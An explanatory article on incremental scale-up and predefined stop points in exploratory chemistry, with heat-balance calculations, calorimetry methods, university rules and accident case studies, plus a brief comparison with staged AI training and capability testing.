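# Incremental Scale-Up and Predefined Stop Points in Exploratory Experiments, and the Comparison with Staged AI Training

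## What incremental scale-up and stop points are

Incremental scale-up is the practice of enlarging a chemical reaction through several separate runs, each moderately larger than the last, instead of going straight from a test amount to the amount the chemist wants. Several university safety guides limit each batch to three times the size of the previous one. Under that limit, a chemist who has made 100 mg of a new compound and wants 10 g would make batches of 0.3 g, 0.9 g, 2.7 g, 8.1 g and 10 g. Before each of these five enlargements, someone decides whether to go ahead. A planned sequence of runs of the same reaction at increasing size is called a *scale series*. Each enlargement in it is a *scale step*, which chemists give as a factor, such as threefold.

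Because each step multiplies the batch size, even a large scale-up takes few steps. Chemistry World's *Scaling up reactions is easy to get wrong*, a column by a synthetic chemist, gives the hypothetical example of a drug researcher who starts from the same 100 mg and now needs half a kilogram for the next preclinical tests. If each batch is three times the size of the last, that takes eight enlargements. Each step takes time and material. In the 10 g case, the batches up to and including 8.1 g already add up to 12.1 g, so a chemist who can pool them needs the final 10 g run only if all of the product should come from one flask.

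### Small steps and stop points

The practice has two parts, and a laboratory can have either without the other.

Small steps limit how much can go wrong at once. A batch three times larger than the last holds three times the chemical energy of one the chemist has already watched from start to finish, compared with a hundred times for a hundredfold increase. Small steps also limit waste. The University of Rochester's *Rules of Thumb* recommend going up by no more than three to four times "in case the reaction begins to lose efficiency", which is a concern about yield rather than safety.

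Even a modest increase in scale can still be unsafe, because a large flask loses heat less readily than a small one. The Chemistry World columnist remembers a heat-releasing preparation from graduate school that was said to "just stay inside" a one-litre flask, and it did. When a colleague doubled the amounts in a two-litre flask, the contents went everywhere. Doubling is well within any threefold rule, so the colleague also needed a rule about the first result. If a mixture barely stays in its flask, that is a reason not to make a bigger batch until somebody has worked out how to control it.

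A *stop point* is that kind of rule. It is a condition, written down before the work begins, at which the work halts until a named person decides whether it may continue. The University of Illinois advises its chemists not to scale up further if standard methods cannot control the heat of a reaction. A laboratory can turn this advice into a stop point by setting a numerical limit, such as an internal temperature, and naming the person who decides whether to continue.

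Heat is the usual worry because of *thermal runaway*, in which a reaction produces heat faster than the heat can escape, and so speeds up further. Some reactions also have an *induction period*, a slow first phase after which they accelerate. A chemist who mistakes this slow phase for a sign of safety and keeps adding reactant makes a runaway more likely once the reaction accelerates.

The Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that assists roughly 1,000 users a year, has used a form since 2016 to set written limits on experiments. *Performing Hazard Analyses and Setting Triggers for Reevaluation in Lab-Scale Chemical Reactions* (Mattox, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes the form. The researcher enters a range for every condition that may vary. The sample entries are heating between 150 and 250 °C, argon or nitrogen as the inert gas, a reaction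 time of ten minutes to three hours, and 0.5 to 2.0 g of sodium borohydride, a solid that can release a lot of hydrogen. The researcher works independently within those ranges. The Foundry calls a planned change beyond them a *trigger for reevaluation*, and the researcher must discuss the hazards with the supervisor again before continuing. The Foundry also asks for a revised form and a new discussion before any scale-up.

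The Foundry's term is narrower than "stop point" because it covers only changes that the researcher intends. Mattox and colleagues rely on judgement for unintended changes in the reaction. Whoever sees a problem stops at once, even if every number is in range.

### Exploratory work and production

Exploratory chemistry needs both parts because nobody has yet tested the procedure at the new scale, and often nobody has made the compound before. Reidy (2021), writing from a university's research safety office, described such a case to a safety mailing list. A researcher wanted to scale up a synthesis from 100 mg to 5 g, in intermediate steps, with a novel compound that Reidy took to be iodomethyl diazirine. The researcher also wanted to know whether the compound was explosive, but as far as Reidy knew, nobody on campus had the equipment to measure that. At threefold a step, 5 g is only four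 steps from 100 mg, but the researcher lacked the measurement most relevant to deciding whether to take the first step.

The other reason is that the person running the reaction usually wants the product. In the experience of Mattox and colleagues, researchers very commonly want to exceed their original limits, with a higher temperature or a larger batch. The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a US federal case study, describes what can happen as a result. In January 2010 a graduate student lost three fingers and injured an eye in a detonation. For about a month he and a junior colleague had been making an explosive nickel compound in batches of 50 to 300 mg. Testing used up the material. A drop-hammer test, which measures how easily a sample explodes when struck by a falling weight, takes 15 to 20 mg per drop and needs several drops from different heights.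 The students worried that small batches might differ from one another, so they decided to make a single batch of about 10 g.

They did not consult the two professors in charge, and no written rule required them to. The new batch was about 33 times the size of the largest earlier batch and 200 times the size of the smallest. (Mattox and colleagues, who retell the accident, give the increase as 100 mg to 10 g.) Wanting one uniform batch was scientifically reasonable, but making it in one step skipped every decision that a scale series would have required along the way.

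The laboratory did have a limit of 100 mg, but the professors had told only some students about it, by word of mouth. None of the students the Board interviewed knew it was a strict limit; they had in mind "very small amounts", on the order of 200 to 300 mg. The two students had also found that small quantities wet with water or hexane did not explode when struck, and they assumed the same was true of larger quantities. A written limit that named someone to consult might not have changed their minds, but they would have known whom to ask. After the accident the professors restricted their laboratories to 50 mg, which put the stop point for this kind of material before the first scale-up.

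Stop points work better against deliberate decisions to scale up than against mistakes, because a limit on quantity is of little use until someone compares it with the actual quantity. About three years earlier, a student in the same research groups had used the wrong units and made 30 g of an energetic material. The professor found out only by asking at a group meeting how much there was.

Production chemistry has, as Mattox and colleagues put it, documented operating procedures and preplanned responses to hazards, while exploratory work often has no established protocol and no guidance on how to change one. A plant often makes a limited number of products under well-defined conditions, so its operators know what normal operation looks like and can recognise a departure from it. Even batch size can be chosen for convenience. Lab Manager's *How to Scale Up a New Synthesis Reaction* describes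 chemists who plan batches to use up whole containers of whichever material is hardest to handle. A chemist scaling up a new compound has no record of normal behaviour to compare with, because each run in the series is also the first observation of how a batch of that size behaves.

Industry uses a process called management of change when someone wants to depart from a procedure. The Chemical Safety Board cites the US Department of Energy's explosives manual as an example. Under the manual, a contractor applies in writing for an exemption, an experienced engineer reviews the request, and an approved request must include a plan for any added risk. A research laboratory cannot copy this directly because most of its work involves changing procedures, and the Board found no guidelines for laboratories on handling this. Ranges with triggers are one workable compromise, since they let the researcher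 work freely within set limits and involve a second person when a limit is reached.

It is generally agreed that the second person should be the supervisor. The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), an American safety handbook, gives whoever performs the experiment the primary responsibility for judging its hazards, and has the supervisor check and authorise that judgement. Texas Tech relied on students to notice when they needed advice. A required sign-off moves the decision to someone who isn't performing the experiment, though the supervisor may also want the product.

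### Training an AI model

Companies that build the most capable AI models also enlarge them in stages and test them as they do so, and some have written policies on when to halt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying method, deep learning. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections whose strengths, called weights or parameters, can be adjusted. The developer runs large amounts of data through the network, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Programmers do not write the resulting abilities themselves. New abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and researchers still understand the inner workings poorly, so developers have to test a model to learn what it can do.

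A *training run* is one continuous process of adjusting a model's parameters, on data or by trial and reward. In the first, broad stage, called *pre-training*, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other material. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks. Much of post-training is now *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model acts and receives a score, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now undergo RL to improve their reasoning.

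Developers measure the size of a training run mainly by *compute*, the amount of calculation it uses. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and specialised labour. Raw compute understates progress when methods improve, so some developers prefer *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the calculation, a run that uses the new method and as much calculation as before counts as twice as large. Effective compute is a rough measure of how far a developer has scaled a model, and it may be getting rougher because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

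During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. The term does not imply an inspection or a decision, but the developer can test a checkpoint. The most relevant tests here are *capability tests*, which evaluate whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice develop a biological weapon. Their results need careful interpretation because Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

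Some developers commit to new capability tests after an *evaluation interval*, a fixed increase in effective compute or a fixed length of time. A developer may then use the results in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

No published work appears to compare the two practices at length, and the chemists' guides were not written with AI in mind, so any lesson carried from one to the other is an inference. In chemistry, small steps and stop points keep each increase in scale modest and let chemists halt the work before it causes harm. Whether AI developers' intervals, tests and pauses do the same for a training run depends on whether developers can predict a larger model's dangers from a smaller one, and on whether anyone at the stop point can both recognize the danger and make the work stop.

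## Why a larger batch can behave differently

The heat-releasing preparation stayed inside a one-litre flask but erupted from a two-litre one, even though the ingredients were the same. A reaction produces heat throughout its volume, but most of that heat has to leave through the wall of the flask, and volume increases faster than the area of the wall. The larger batch therefore produced twice the heat but had less than twice the surface through which to lose it.

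### Volume and surface

Suppose a chemist triples a batch and moves it to a larger flask of the same shape. Heat production triples, but the area of wall touching the liquid grows only by a factor of 2.08 (three to the power two-thirds), so each millilitre has 31% less surface to cool through. A single hundredfold step reduces the surface per millilitre by 78%. Four threefold steps, an 81-fold increase in total, reduce it by 77%, but the chemist sees the effect of each step before taking the next.

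*An Experiment to Illustrate the Hazards of Exothermic Reaction Scale-Up* (Clark, Lei and colleagues, 2017) describes a class exercise on this problem. Students mix hydrogen peroxide with potassium iodide, which makes the peroxide break down into water and oxygen and release heat. They use round flasks of 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 ml, each 45% full and standing in ice water. The concentrations and the starting temperature, about 8 °C, are the same in every flask. In the three smaller flasks, the ice bath kept the reaction under control. In the largest, which was only twice the size of the next, the temperature shot up, steam escaped, and the reaction was over in less than ten minutes.

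Between the smallest flask and the largest, the wall area per millilitre fell by 55%. The heat transfer coefficient also fell, from 320 to 230 watts per square metre of wall per degree of temperature difference, because the same stir bar at the same setting mixed the large flask less well. Together, these changes left each millilitre in the largest flask with about a third of the cooling it had in the smallest. Some of the student groups blamed the coefficient for the runaway until they got their reports back. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues recalculated the largest flask with the average coefficient of all four flasks, 280 watts, and their model still predicted a runaway. The smaller wall area per millilitre was therefore the main cause.

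MFG Chemical's 30-gallon test reactor had enough cooling for its reaction. In 2004 the company ran the reaction at 4,000 gallons, about 133 times the volume, and lost control of it. Clark and colleagues report that toxic vapour escaped for eight hours and more than 200 families had to leave their homes.

An earlier teaching experiment, described in *Scaling up effects in the organic laboratory* (Persson and Lindström, 2004), compared three batch sizes of a more typical laboratory synthesis. It used a Diels–Alder reaction between maleic anhydride and cyclopentadiene, which joins the two molecules into a ring. The University of Utah's *safety moment*, a short set of teaching slides, gives the batches as 0.75, 7.5 and 30 g, each run for 15 minutes at room temperature and at the same concentration. If the flasks have the same shape, the surface area per unit of volume falls by 71% from the smallest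 batch to the largest. Persson and Lindström found significant differences in heat evolution between the three. They also showed that adding either small glass helices or water to the mixture could control the excess heat. Unlike an ice bath, the glass and water absorb heat inside the flask, so the same amount of energy warms the contents less.

The Utah slides use this experiment to support a "rule of three". The experiment is good evidence that scale matters, but its steps were tenfold and fourfold, so it doesn't support three as the right factor.

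### When cooling can no longer keep up

A larger batch gets warmer because of its geometry. Whether doubling a stable batch makes it suddenly run away also depends on how heat production and heat loss respond to temperature. Heat loss rises in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and its bath, while heat production rises exponentially because warmer molecules react faster.

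The Soviet chemist N. N. Semenov put these two facts into mathematical form in 1927–28. He had been studying electrical insulators, which can fail in much the same way when current warms the material, the warm material conducts better, and more current flows. *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion* (Semenov, 1942) explains the theory for gases in a closed vessel, but the same balance describes a stirred liquid in a flask.

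Let T₀ be the temperature of the bath in kelvin and P₀ the heat that the reaction would produce per second at that temperature. The activation energy E measures how steeply the reaction speeds up on warming, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. Close to the bath temperature, every additional RT₀²/E degrees multiplies the rate by e, about 2.72. It is therefore convenient to count the excess temperature in units of that size and to call the result θ:

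θ = (T − T₀) ÷ (RT₀²/E)

Heat production at temperature T is then P₀e^θ. Heat loss is UAθ(RT₀²/E), where U is the heat transfer coefficient and A the area of the wall. The mixture settles at a steady temperature when the two are equal. Collecting the constants into one number, ψ, gives

θe^(−θ) = ψ, where ψ = P₀ ÷ (UA × RT₀²/E)

Chemists call ψ the Semenov number. It compares heat production with cooling. P₀ grows with volume and A with surface area, so tripling the batch volume multiplies ψ by 1.44.

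The left-hand side of the equation, θe^(−θ), starts at zero, rises to a maximum of 1/e (0.368) at θ = 1, and then declines. If ψ is below 0.368, the mixture can settle at a steady temperature no more than one unit above the bath. A small warming there raises heat loss more than heat production, so the mixture cools back to that temperature. If ψ is above 0.368, the equation has no solution. Heat production exceeds heat loss at every temperature, and the mixture keeps heating. The chemistry does not change at this threshold, so a chemist can cross it without warning. Semenov credits the Dutch chemist van 't Hoff with seeing the essence of this in the 1880s, and notes that the temperature at which a substance ignites therefore depends on how well heat can escape and is not a fixed property of the substance.

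In an example with invented but ordinary numbers, the activation energy is 80 kJ/mol and the bath is at 300 K (27 °C), so RT₀²/E is 9.35 K. The first batch has a ψ of 0.1, and the chemist then triples the batch repeatedly.

| Batch size | ψ | Steady excess over the bath | Growth of the excess in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.10 | 1.0 K | – |
| 3× | 0.14 | 1.6 K | 1.53 times |
| 9× | 0.21 | 2.6 K | 1.60 times |
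| 27× | 0.30 | 4.6 K | 1.79 times |
| 81× | 0.43 | none: the reaction runs away | – |

A batch more than about 50 times the size of the first has no steady temperature, so tripling the 27× batch, or even doubling it, would fail. The temperature excess at 27× is only 4.6 K, small enough that many chemists would not remark on it.

The chemist can use the same equation to set a stop point in advance. A threefold step multiplies ψ by 1.44, so the next batch has a steady temperature only if the current ψ is below 0.368 ÷ 1.44, or 0.255. That corresponds to θ = 0.37, which for this reaction means the mixture is about 3.5 K above its bath. The rule is therefore to take no further threefold step once the excess is greater than that. In the table, this rule allows the step to 27×, because the excess beforehand is 2.6 K, but not the step to 81×, because the excess has by then reached 4.6 K.

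This limit includes no safety margin. A batch that ran 3.4 K above its bath would pass, and the next one would run about 8 K above, close to thermal runaway. A more careful chemist could set the limit at 2 K, which leaves room for two threefold steps instead of one. The limit also depends on the activation energy, which a chemist working with a new compound may not know. If the activation energy is 100 kJ/mol instead of 80, the limit drops from 3.5 K to 2.8 K.

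The last column of the table provides a way around that problem. If warming did not speed up the reaction, each threefold step would multiply the excess by 1.44. Any growth beyond that comes from the feedback. On the same assumptions, if the excess grows by a factor of more than about 1.67 in one threefold step, the reaction will run away at the next, whatever the activation energy. But this method compares two small numbers, so a thermometer error of half a degree could easily hide the signal.

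### Where the temperature limit fails

*The Semenov Model* (Binous and Higgins, 2012) states two of the theory's assumptions: the mixture has the same temperature throughout, and the wall is as cold as the surroundings. The stop point derived above also requires that the reaction keeps up its initial rate, that only one reaction occurs, that each square centimetre of wall cools as well in a large flask as in a small one, and that all the reactants are in the flask from the start.

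A real batch uses up its reactants, so its reaction rate eventually falls. Semenov's version leaves out this consumption, and Gray objects in *Critical behaviour in chemically reacting systems* that it cannot properly be derived from the full equations, which include it. In practice, the omission makes the limit too cautious. *Thermal Explosions with Extensive Reactant Consumption* (1983) calculates that, with consumption included, the critical value of ψ can be as much as two or three times the classical 0.368.

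The peroxide experiment allows a check on this. Putting the constants that Clark and colleagues used into Semenov's ratio gives roughly 0.29, 0.46, 0.58 and 0.90 for the four flasks. These figures are approximate because one of the constants is an estimate. By the classical limit, the 250 and 500 ml flasks should have run away too, but they did not. The real threshold for this mixture is therefore somewhere between 1.6 and 2.4 times the classical one, which is within the range of the 1983 calculation. A chemist should not rely on this extra margin, though, because it is smallest for the mixtures that release the most heat.

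Unequal cooling has the opposite effect. In the peroxide flasks, the heat transfer coefficient fell by 28% over a tenfold increase, or about 15% per threefold step. If the same happened in the worked example, the reaction would run away at 27 times the size of the first batch, one step sooner, and the stop point would drop from 3.5 K to about 2.7 K.

The problem is worse in unstirred material, such as a powder or a paste too thick to mix, because heat has to travel through the substance to reach the wall. Semenov gives the limit for this case, which his colleague Frank-Kamenetsky worked out, and it depends on the square of the radius. Tripling the batch size then multiplies the ratio of heating to cooling by 2.08, as much as a ninefold increase does in a well-stirred flask.

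A chemist who adds a reactant slowly can control heat production through the rate of addition, provided each drop reacts as it arrives. The flask then never holds much unreacted material. If the mixture is too cold or still in an induction period, the reactant accumulates, much as if the chemist had added it all at once.

The assumption of a single reaction is the most dangerous one, because temperature readings may not reveal that it is false. Suppose the mixture in the worked example can also decompose, with an activation energy of 150 kJ/mol, and that at 300 K this decomposition produces a ten-thousandth as much heat as the main reaction. It would add less than a thousandth of a degree to the temperature excess. At 400 K the decomposition would run 3.4 million times faster and produce about 340 times as much heat as the main reaction did at 300 K. A batch that stayed within the 3.5 K limit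 would not reach 400 K while the bath was working, but it could if the stirrer stopped or the ice melted, and every earlier run in the scale series would have looked normal.

*Pilot Plant Reactive Chemistry Incidents* (Hendershot and Ness, 2005) describes a small manufacturing plant that had for years dissolved one compound in another at about 95 °C. No reaction was intended, so there was no self-heating to observe. The plant then moved the work to a new tank, further from the next piece of equipment, and raised the temperature to 130 °C so that the solution would still arrive hot enough. A review team approved the change. The safety data sheets listed both materials as stable up to at least about 180 °C. In the first batch, the mixture decomposed and the pressure burst the tank's safety disk. Later tests showed that the mixture decomposed at about 130 °C.

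Testing the actual mixture at temperatures above the plant's intended operating temperature would have caught this. No limit on excess temperature would have caught it, because there was no excess at 95 °C.

### Stirring, gas and handling time

Poor mixing slows the escape of heat and lets one part of the batch run hotter than the rest. A side reaction can then begin in the hot spot while a thermometer elsewhere in the batch shows a normal temperature. Hendershot and Ness point out that cold spots are also hazardous. The reaction slows next to a cooling coil, so unreacted material builds up, and it may all react later when the temperature rises. Magnetic stir bars don't stir large, thick mixtures well, and both the University of Illinois and Stanford Environmental Health & Safety's *Scale Up Safety* recommend a motor-driven overhead stirrer.

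The amount of gas also grows with the volume of the mixture, while the opening it escapes through may stay the same size. The 45 ml of mixture in the smallest peroxide flask can give off about 3.5 litres of oxygen, over half an hour or more. The largest flask can give off about 35 litres, and it did so in less than ten minutes. A hypodermic needle through a rubber stopper, a common vent for small reactions, can let pressure build up on a larger scale, and both universities advise against it. Pharma Manufacturing's *Integrating Safety Testing into Pharma Process Scale-up* distinguishes reactions that give off vapour from those that give off permanent gas, and rates the first as easier to control. Vapour carries heat away as the liquid boils, and a condenser can turn it back into liquid, whereas a permanent gas such as oxygen or nitrogen has to be vented.

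Larger batches also take longer at every stage. Stanford Environmental Health & Safety warns that heating, cooling and quenching (destroying leftover reactive material) all take more time. A mixture that stayed warm for twenty minutes in a small run may stay warm for several hours in a large one. If it decomposes slowly, the small run may have ended before the decomposition became noticeable.

### What a chemist can measure beforehand

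Some of the relevant quantities do not depend on batch size, so a chemist can determine them before scaling up. The simplest is the *adiabatic temperature rise*, which is how much the mixture would warm if the reaction ran to completion and no heat escaped. It equals the reactant concentration times the heat of reaction, divided by the heat needed to warm a litre of the mixture by one degree.

In the peroxide experiment, 6.529 moles per litre at 98 kJ per mole would release 640 kJ per litre. If a litre weighs a kilogram and takes 4.18 kJ to warm by one degree, as water does, the temperature would rise by 153 K. Starting from 8 °C, the mixture would in theory reach about 160 °C, well past its boiling point of about 104 °C. Clark and colleagues warn that the largest flask may come close to boiling, and they call for protective equipment suited to boiling liquids. The 100 ml batch had the same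 theoretical temperature rise and the same potential for a runaway, but it hardly warmed because of its cooling.

Dilution is the easiest remedy. The University of Illinois suggests keeping concentrations between 0.1 and 1 mole per litre on average. With the same heat of reaction in water, these concentrations would produce temperature rises of 2.3 K and 23 K. A reaction that can warm itself by only 2.3 K is safe from runaway at any scale, even without cooling, provided that nothing else in the mixture reacts at the slightly higher temperature. Organic solvents take less heat to warm than water, so the temperature rise is larger, often about double.

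In Hendershot and Ness's check, the chemist adds the adiabatic rise to the working temperature, then asks whether the mixture would boil at the resulting temperature and whether the ingredients would remain stable, both separately and mixed. This covers a cooling failure, which is also the starting point of the widely used Stoessel classification of thermal hazards, according to a Purdue University guide. In 2007, an inadequate cooling system at T2 Laboratories in Florida led to an explosion that killed four people and injured 32. The adiabatic rise accounts only for reactions the chemist has thought of, and it doesn't show how fast the temperature would climb.

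*Differential scanning calorimetry* helps to find unexpected reactions. The instrument heats a few milligrams of sample next to an empty reference pan and records the difference in heat flow between them. A peak shows that the sample has begun to release heat, and the size of the peak gives the energy released. The test uses so little material that it suits a chemist who has only 100 mg of a new compound. But it does not reproduce stirring or the slow addition of reactants, and testing a pure product does not show how the reaction mixture will behave, as the blending accident shows. The temperature at which a peak appears also depends on the heating rate, so a substance may decompose overnight in a warm flask at a temperature where a quick scan showed no peak.

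*Reaction calorimetry* measures the intended reaction instead. The chemist runs the reaction in a small stirred vessel, usually at constant temperature, and records heat production from minute to minute as the reactants go in. This gives the total heat, the peak rate, and how much unreacted material has built up at any moment. Pharma Manufacturing recommends measuring the rate and volume of gas in the same experiment. Reaction calorimetry does not show how the mixture behaves well above its normal temperature. Mettler Toledo, which makes both kinds of instrument, therefore advises using them together. Reaction calorimetry gives the temperature a failed batch could reach, and the scan indicates what would happen at that temperature.

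The time the chemist would have to respond can be estimated from the *time to maximum rate*, which is how long a mixture takes to reach its fastest reaction if no heat escapes. ASTM (2019), a standard for estimating thermal hazards, lists this measure. For a simple reaction, it is roughly RT²/E divided by the initial rate of self-heating. In the worked example, a mixture at 300 K that warmed itself by one degree an hour would take about nine hours. At 310 K, it would take three and a half. Someone who noticed a failed stirrer in the morning might have the rest of the day to deal with it at 300 K, but only until about midday at 310 K.

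The time to maximum rate can also be used to calculate ψ in Semenov's condition. ψ is the *cooling time*, in which a warm, unreactive liquid in the flask loses about 63% of its excess temperature, divided by the time to maximum rate. Clark and colleagues measured cooling using only hot water, the flask and the ice bath. From their figures, the cooling time is about 105 seconds in the smallest flask and 328 seconds in the largest, while the peroxide mixture at 0 °C would need about 364 seconds to reach its maximum rate. A chemist who has the time to maximum rate from a calorimeter can therefore estimate ψ before running the next batch by filling the next flask with water and timing how it cools. Of all the measurements here, this is the closest substitute for a scale step that avoids the risk.

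The initial rate of self-heating is a poor predictor for decompositions that produce their own catalyst, because these start slowly and speed up as the product builds up. In *Determination of long-term stabilities of weak autocatalytically decomposing substances*, Zink, Kimpel and colleagues (2025) write that such substances are quite challenging to assess and that technical regulations offer no specific support, so assessors usually assume the worst case. This is safe, but it may rule out work that would have been harmless.

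Calorimetry can replace part of a scale-up series, mainly by measuring how much heat a reaction can release and how quickly. The chemist still has to make and observe a larger batch to learn whether the stirrer can mix a thick slurry, whether the vent is wide enough, and what happens to a solution left on the bench for an unplanned night.

Many exploratory laboratories have none of these data. Pharma Manufacturing's article, by a manager at a company that does such tests, says that safety studies ideally belong in every stage of development, but that companies usually turn to them when a process is close to the pilot plant. She has an interest in selling tests earlier, but she is also well placed to know when clients ask for them. ESCIS, a safety commission of the Swiss chemical industry, likewise argues that chemists can make a process much safer while they are still designing it. The American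 Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Ensure Safe Scaleup* (2019) gives one reason they often don't, which is that research staff overlook or play down hazards that seem inconsequential at a small scale.

There are also practical obstacles. Reidy's colleague had no instrument on campus that could test the possibly explosive compound. A laboratory that makes a new compound every week would need new measurements every week, mostly for reactions it will never repeat. Even when a hazard is known, the person running the reaction may not know about it. Hendershot and Ness describe a pilot plant where a double charge of sodium hydroxide set off a violent side reaction. The chemists working on the process had known about that reaction, but nobody had told the operators.

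The amount of material available is often the tightest limit on testing. A scan uses a few milligrams, which most projects can spare, so it is the obvious first test. A reaction calorimeter typically needs tens of millilitres of mixture or more, which a chemist cannot easily spare until well into the scale series. Until then, the main source of data on the heat of the reaction is the thermometer in the previous batch.

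## Planning a scale series: first amount, step size and written limits

A chemist who relies on temperature readings from the previous batch needs to plan the series so that each batch is a good guide to the next. Before the first run, the chemist chooses how much to start with, how much to increase at each step, what to leave unchanged, how big the largest batch may be, and who can approve it. Several universities publish rules on these choices. Most limit each increase to a factor of about three, but they differ on which reactions the limit covers and what happens when someone wants to exceed it.

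### The first amount

For a reaction new to the chemist, the University of Rochester suggests using one millimole of starting material, if enough is available. A millimole is a fixed number of molecules, so its weight depends on the compound. It weighs 100 mg if the molecular weight is 100, and 400 mg if it is 400. Measuring in moles is useful for estimating heat, because a reaction releases a certain amount of heat per mole. At Rochester's default concentration of 0.1 mole per litre, a millimole goes into 10 ml of solvent, which is dilute enough to keep the adiabatic temperature rise of most reactions small.

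If the starting material is scarce, Rochester suggests dividing it into three or four portions, so that a failed run does not use up everything, or working with 10 mg. It also lets chemists begin with one or even five grams if they need a lot of product, know similar procedures or feel sure of success. The University of Minnesota's safety alert *Chemical Reaction Explosion* (2020) is stricter and advises always running an untested reaction on less than a gram first. Minnesota's advice is the better default, because the university issued it after an accident in which experience with similar procedures was one reason nobody started small.

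Even a millimole may be too much of a compound that might explode. Minnesota advises chemists to use protective equipment that could contain the worst case. Chemists can also apply this advice when choosing the first amount, by keeping the batch small enough that the fume hood, blast shield and gloves would be sufficient if all of it exploded at once. That amount varies by compound. Stanford Environmental Health & Safety considers 10 g moderate for a routine esterification, but excessively large for a highly hazardous reagent such as trimethylsilyldiazomethane.

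One successful small run is also weak evidence. Mattox and colleagues strongly recommend that a reaction work reliably several times on a small scale before anyone plans a larger run. Repeats show how much identical runs vary. If the temperature in three 100 mg runs peaks at 1, 1.5 and 3 K above the bath, a 3 K peak at 300 mg may have nothing to do with the larger amount.

### How large a step

Stanford sets the firmest limit and never allows a run more than three times the size of the previous one. The University of Illinois, which updated its rules in May 2026, applies a threefold maximum to hazardous reactions but allows larger steps for "more mundane" ones. Wesleyan University's *When Not to Proceed without Reviewing Safety Procedures* says that laboratory workers should usually stop for a review if the volume of chemicals increases by 200%, which means it triples, though the figure could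 be misread as a doubling. The Molecular Foundry sets no fixed factor and treats every scale-up as a trigger for reevaluation.

| Institution | Step size | Beyond that size | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Environmental Health & Safety | At most threefold | Not allowed | The principal investigator, before any scale-up |
| University of Illinois | At most threefold if hazardous, no figure if mundane | Not allowed if hazardous | No approver named |
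| Wesleyan University | No maximum | Review, usually from threefold | No approver named |
| University of Rochester | Three- to fourfold at most | Advised against | No approver named |
| Molecular Foundry (Mattox and colleagues) | No fixed factor | Every scale-up needs a revised form and a discussion | The supervisor |

Wesleyan's rule does not specify which earlier amount to compare a new batch with. A worker who compares each batch with the last one could double the amount five times, a 32-fold increase, without reaching the threshold. Comparing with the last amount that someone reviewed would prevent this. The Foundry avoids the problem by requiring a discussion at every enlargement, though this takes more of the supervisor's time.

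A limit on step size still leaves the chemist some choice about spacing. Tripling from 100 mg reaches 8.1 g after four steps, so the fifth step, to 10 g, is small. The chemist could instead spread the five steps evenly and make 0.25, 0.63, 1.6, 4 and 10 g. Each step is then about 2.5-fold, and the batches before the last total 6.6 g instead of 12.1 g.

Some process chemists, who develop reactions for manufacture, reject a fixed scale-up factor. In a blog post on catastrophic failure (a ruined batch, not an injury) during scale-up, KiloMentor (2018) argues that the step size should depend on the cost of the materials at risk and the likelihood of losing them. The early stages of a synthesis usually use cheap materials that a chemist can replace quickly, so KiloMentor would allow larger steps there. If there are signs of a physical hazard, KiloMentor calls for slow scaling.

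The two rules should be applied in that order, so that a chemist considers cost only after establishing that the next batch is safe. Cheap material reduces the financial cost of a failed batch but does not make the batch safer, and it removes one of the ordinary reasons for keeping batches small. In the Minnesota accident, the researcher ran the reaction on a larger scale because the starting materials were cheap and easy to get.

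### Where "three" comes from

Neither Stanford nor Illinois gives a reason for choosing three. They are not independent sources, since they share the same size classes, much of their wording and most of their references. The University of Utah cites two works for its "rule of three". One is Persson and Lindström's teaching experiment, which compared tenfold and fourfold steps. The other is Rochester's list of rules of thumb on Not Voodoo, a website of practical advice for organic chemists that dates from 2004. Of these guides, only Rochester's gives a reason for the number, and that reason concerns yield.

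Utah does not apply the number strictly either. Its sample series is 100 mg, 300 mg and 1 g, and the second step is 3.3-fold, slightly over Stanford's limit. The same slides include a synthesis, a solvent-free melt at 180 °C, that goes from 1 g to 2 g and then eightfold to 16 g. The slides are too brief to show whether this is an example to follow or a warning.

In 2018 a chemical inventory technician at Dartmouth asked a mailing list of chemical safety specialists for articles that quantified the risks of larger reactions. Wood-Black (2018), in *Papers on risks of scaling up reactions*, recommended a symposium book and described some general risks, such as waste that goes unnoticed in a small run. Hill (2018), in the same thread, pointed to a short section on scale in Bretherick's handbook of reactive hazards. Neither reply included a step factor or any data. There appears to be no published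 derivation or trial of the threefold limit, so it is best to call it a rule of thumb.

Guides often recommend small steps because a larger flask has less wall area per millilitre. That is a sound reason for small steps, but not for a factor of three in particular. The table below applies Semenov's heat balance to the invented reaction from the worked example, with an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol and a bath at 27 °C. The last column gives the temperature excess in the current batch above which the reaction would run away at the next step.

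| Step factor | Steps from 100 mg to 10 g | Wall area per millilitre lost in one step | Excess above which the next step runs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 21% | 4.3 K |
| 3 | 5 | 31% | 3.5 K |
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 3.0 K |
| 10 | 2 | 54% | 2.0 K |
| 100 | 1 | 78% | 0.8 K |

The figures in the table change smoothly, with no threshold at a factor of three, but the larger the step, the smaller the temperature excess that warns against it. Before a hundredfold step, an excess of just over 0.8 K is too much, and a thermometer that is off by half a degree could hide it. Before a threefold step, the warning would be an excess of at least 3.5 K, which is easy to read. But 2 K is also readable, so a careful chemist considering only heat could defend a factor of four or five, and perhaps ten.

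A fixed factor also stays the same however close the current batch is to its limit. In this example, tripling a batch that ran 0.1 K above its bath would hardly matter, but tripling one that ran 4 K above would end in a runaway. The wall-area argument covers only heat from the intended reaction, so it can't be used to set a safe factor for gas, for a mixture that decomposes slowly, or for a slurry too thick to stir.

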